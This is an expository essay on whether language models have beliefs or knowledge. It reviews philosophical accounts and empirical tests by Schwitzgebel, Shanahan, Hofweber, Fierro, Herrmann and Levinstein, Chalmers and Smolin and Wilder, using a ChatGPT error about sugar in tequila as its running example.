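Eric Schwitzgebel describes mixed cases differently. Many philosophers hold that believing something means having a set of dispositions. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), these can be dispositions to behave in certain ways, to enter other mental states and, on some versions of this view, to have conscious experiences. A person may have only part of the set. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) describes one of Schwitzgebel's examples, someone who sincerely professes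 equality and reasons accordingly but gives racially biased responses in tests of automatic associations. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between believing, because it would be inaccurate to say either that the person believes in equality or that the person doesn't.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests treating models in a similar way. If a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, it has a false belief. If its answer depends on the prompt, it has no stable belief but may have beliefs relative to a context. ChatGPT and the sugar would be an in-between case. This verdict is probably the most natural one, but by itself it is little help in predicting when the model will answer correctly.

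### Whether a text predictor can believe anything

Murray Shanahan makes a more radical objection in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts which text comes next. On this view, ChatGPT never knew that tequila contains no sugar, and a bare model wouldn't know it even if it answered every question about tequila perfectly. If Shanahan is right, the argument from failed use is unnecessary.

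Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training optimises with how the resulting system works. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people still keep track of the truth about many things, because doing so helped their ancestors survive. Keeping track of the truth could likewise help a model predict text, though whether it does is an empirical question.

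Hofweber and colleagues partly agree with Shanahan. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that one is a head chef when one isn't. If a model has only learned to predict text, its internal states succeed when they help predict the text, whether or not they are true. Even an accurate picture of the world inside the network would count as good only because it helped with prediction, so they conclude that such a model has no beliefs.

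Further training can change this. If people reward truthful answers, the model's internal states may acquire the function of representing the world accurately, and they can then be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues admit that people giving feedback reward what they think is true, so the connection to truth is looser.

This account makes belief depend on a model's history. If two models had identical weights, but one got them through training for truthfulness and the other by a freak accident, only the first would have beliefs, even though both would behave identically. That is hard to accept for someone who wants the concept of belief to predict behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid the problem by asking what role a state plays in the model now.

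The same reasoning determines whether a model ought to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish systems that break the norms of rationality from systems to which those norms don't apply. A person with contradictory beliefs breaks the norms, but they don't apply to a toaster. They also don't apply to a model trained only to predict text, because text on the internet contains contradictions that a faithful model should reproduce. A model trained for truthfulness is subject to the norms, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true.

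ChatGPT had been trained with human feedback, so its contradiction about sugar was arguably a failure of rationality. If so, the contradiction weakens the argument from failed use, since only something with beliefs can be irrational. It is also hard to tell when a model has broken a norm, because it learned from contradictory text before anyone trained it to be truthful, and a contradiction may simply reproduce that text.

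To apply norms of coherence to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues need a way to measure them. They ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, $as(p)$, and all the ways of saying no, $ds(p)$. The model's credence, or degree of belief, is

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose a model assigns 7% probability to forms of yes, 63% to forms of no, and 30% to disclaimers and other replies in response to "tequila contains sugar". Its credence in that claim is 0.07/0.70, or 0.10. If its credence in "tequila contains no sugar" is 0.70, the two credences add up to 0.80, but they should add up to 1.

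The philosopher James Joyce explained why this is a fault in anything that aims at truth. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared distance of each credence from 1 if the statement is true and from 0 if it is false. The table compares the model's credences with the coherent pair 0.20 and 0.80.

| Credences in "sugar" and "no sugar" | Inaccuracy if tequila has sugar | Inaccuracy if it has none |
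|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 and 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whatever the truth about tequila. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in this way.

But the measure depends on a single form of question. If a model retrieves a fact differently depending on the format, multiple-choice or sentence-completion questions could give a different figure, and the formula gives no reason to prefer the one from yes-or-no questions. Hofweber and colleagues also note that the measure doesn't work for a model that can lie.

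### Definitions of knowledge as tests

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that researchers could check in a model. They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. The table shows how many agreed or disagreed with each definition.

| Definition | Besides the statement being true, the model must | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
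|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | be confident of it and everything that follows from it, and believe nothing that implies its opposite | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | be confident of it and have a justification that people can identify | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | have it in a store of known statements | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | believe it only because of an aim at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
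| Successful prediction | probably believe it and its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The respondents judged short statements of the definitions. The statement for true belief left out the condition about consequences, so the survey doesn't show what people think of the full definition.

Fierro and colleagues applied some of the definitions to Llama 3 8B and the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals don't. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by the first definition the model didn't know that they are. By the second definition it did know, because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation when asked. It also knew by the last definition, because the rule that mammals don't lay eggs gives the right answer for nearly all mammals.

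The contradiction is doubtful because "Mammals don't lay eggs" is a generalisation that allows exceptions, like "sweet drinks contain sugar". A biology teacher might give all four of the model's answers and then mention the platypus as the exception. Asking whether every mammal gives birth to live young would have made the test fairer.

Cherniak's objection also applies to the first definition. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians accepted long before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. If knowing the axioms required confidence in everything that follows from them, those mathematicians would not have known the axioms. The definition based on prediction avoids this problem by considering only relevant consequences and allowing some failures, but it again leaves open how many failures are too many.

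The second definition has a different weakness. A model's written explanation may not be the reason for its answer, so a good explanation shows only that the model can produce a justification. Fierro and colleagues accept justifications produced after the model has answered, but a stricter philosopher would want the belief to be based on its justification.

The most popular definition, intellectual virtue, is the hardest to test. Fierro and colleagues suggest looking inside the network for a difference between recalling a fact and guessing it. They treat Biran and colleagues' removal of guessable questions as a first step. But recalling a fact is not the same as aiming at truth, since a model could recall a fact to mislead someone.

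Under the first definition, ChatGPT did not know that tequila contains no sugar, because its claim that tequila has a high sugar content contradicts this. Under the second, it might have known this if it was confident in its conclusion, because it explained how inulin becomes alcohol.

### Four standards applied to one fact

Herrmann and Levinstein leave knowledge aside and ask when something inside a model deserves the name "belief". Suppose a researcher has found a direction in the activations that seems to mark statements as true or false, and wants to know whether it captures a belief that unsweetened tequila contains no sugar. Their four standards would lead to these checks:

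- Accuracy: the direction should correctly classify settled facts that the model has had every chance to learn, such as whether cola, milk and plain tequila contain sugar. A direction that did badly on these couldn't help explain the model's success.
- Coherence: "tequila contains sugar" should get the opposite value, and "tequila is free of sugar" the same one. "Tequila contains no sugar and cola does" should come out true as well.
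- Uniformity: the same direction should work for statements about cities, numbers and animals. If every subject needed its own direction, researchers couldn't use it to find out what the model believes about a new one.
- Use: the model should rely on the direction when it decides what to write. Suppose a user who avoids sugar asks whether to order plain tequila or cola. If the researcher pushes the activations for the fact about tequila towards "false", the model should become less likely to recommend tequila.

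Herrmann and Levinstein want a candidate to meet all four standards to a reasonable degree, because each standard excludes candidates that the others would allow. For example, the early probes that failed on negated sentences would pass a test of accuracy alone, and a test of coherence alone would allow a direction that tracks what most people would say.

They chose accuracy over reasonableness as a criterion for belief, although a believer with misleading evidence can reasonably believe something false. Their reason is practical, since nobody can say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the internet. They also require uniformity for a practical reason. They accept that a model that tracked the truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but not in a form that researchers could easily read.

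The standard of use is the closest to the argument from failed use, and the least precise. True beliefs should make a model better at what it does, including deception, so researchers have to understand its aims before they can predict how its answers should change. The standard also doesn't specify how many tasks a belief must influence. A direction that affected the choice between tequila and cola but not the explanation of a margarita would partly satisfy it, and ChatGPT might have had such a direction.

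### A log of judgments and goals

Chalmers proposes a research programme, "propositional interpretability", that would make such checks routine. It aims to identify both the statements a system represents and the system's attitude to them. Many methods for studying networks find concepts, such as Texas or sugar. Chalmers argues that concepts are not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, since the system could believe a statement, want it to be true, or merely suppose it.

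The aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's main attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. The log would have to be selective because anyone who believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$, so a complete log would never end.

Chalmers also separates dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when asleep, from judgments that are active at the moment. Recall turns a dispositional belief into an active judgment. In a network, dispositional beliefs would be in the weights and active judgments in the activations. If a log of the tequila conversation had recorded "tequila contains no sugar" as an active judgment while ChatGPT wrote that its sugar content was high, the model would have had the fact in mind and contradicted it.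 If the judgment was absent from the log, the model might have had the belief only in its weights, or not at all.

Nobody can produce such a log yet, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. Probes need a separate search for each statement, sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and a written chain of thought can be wrong about what happens inside the model. Editing a model's weights to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome changes how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" but not "Rome has a tower called", so the edit may not have changed a belief about the tower.

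Chalmers thinks that part of the dispute is about words, because several different things can reasonably be called "belief". Researchers who want to avoid that dispute can speak of generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat has. For example, it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. Researchers can then study models' attitudes without deciding whether models have minds. The argument from failed use remains, since one can still ask whether a model uses what it represents.

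### One belief behind sixteen answers

A recent experiment measured how well a single belief explains a model's behaviour. It starts from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a similar view, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

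In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models cases with an unknown yes-or-no answer: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They used 500 cases of each kind and asked 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the answer was to be yes, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

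If a model acts on a belief, one number $z$ between 0 and 1 should predict all 16 answers. For decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1 - P(\text{act})} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{z}{1 - z}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every case but differ between questions. With $\alpha = 1.39$ and $\beta = 2$, for example, the model is equally likely to act or not when $z$ is one third. The larger $\beta$ is, the more sharply its behaviour changes at that point. The researchers estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

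For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models, whose decisions also depended on how the question was worded. Acting when the probability is above one third, accepting a bet at 2 to 1, and treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm should all lead to the same decisions. But weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the question described a bet. Such differences had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

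This is good evidence that the answers of capable models fit together better than the answers of models in many older studies. But the prompt supplied the evidence about each patient or player, so the models didn't have to recall the facts of the case. All 16 questions also concerned the same unknown. A medical calculator that turned a patient's data into a risk score and compared that score with various thresholds would do very well on the kidney questions, and few people would say it has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

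They also examined whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. They had two models reason about each case five separate times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Because the weights were the same throughout, it can be more accurate to attribute a belief to the model in one conversation than to the model in general. This fits the tequila case well, since the ChatGPT that defended the sugar content may have believed something different from the one a user would have met in a new conversation.

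### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The comparison with Lewis is the most favourable one for models, because he clearly had beliefs about Nassau Street despite the contradiction. But his fragments belonged to different situations. Knowing whether he was thinking about the street or the railway would help someone predict which direction he would call north. People's beliefs are often divided by purpose, as when a doctor applies one standard of evidence at work and another at home.

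Whether a fact is available to a model may instead depend on the format of the question. Elhelo and colleagues' results suggest that a fact can be available for a multiple-choice question but not for an open one, although a person would have the same purpose in answering either. The order in which a question mentions two things also matters, and the fact's position in a two-hop question may matter too. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by up to 80% depending on the expressions of certainty in the prompt.

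People's knowledge is also divided this way. Most people can easily confirm that "dreamt" ends in "mt" but struggle to think of it when asked for a word with that ending, and most recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. Elga and Rayo's tables can also describe divisions by format, since a row can stand for any kind of task, but the tables quickly grow long. Six formats, two directions and two positions in a two-hop question already give 24 rows for a single fact. If researchers have to measure each row separately, the table only records what the model does and no longer helps predict it.

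Some divisions in models look more human. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the theory that a model first learns to imitate many characters and that later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. On this theory, a model that states a falsehood while playing a character would resemble an actor, and knowing the role would help predict its answers. But a few words in a prompt can change the role, and models readily act out situations that a prompt only describes, which makes their beliefs much less stable than a person's.

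People can also repair a division. When Lewis brought his three beliefs together, he resolved the contradiction by concluding that both the street and the railway run roughly northeast to southwest. From then on he had one consistent belief for every purpose. A chatbot can make the same kind of correction during a conversation, but doing so doesn't change its weights. Unless the program saves the correction and adds it to later prompts, the next conversation will start with the old division.
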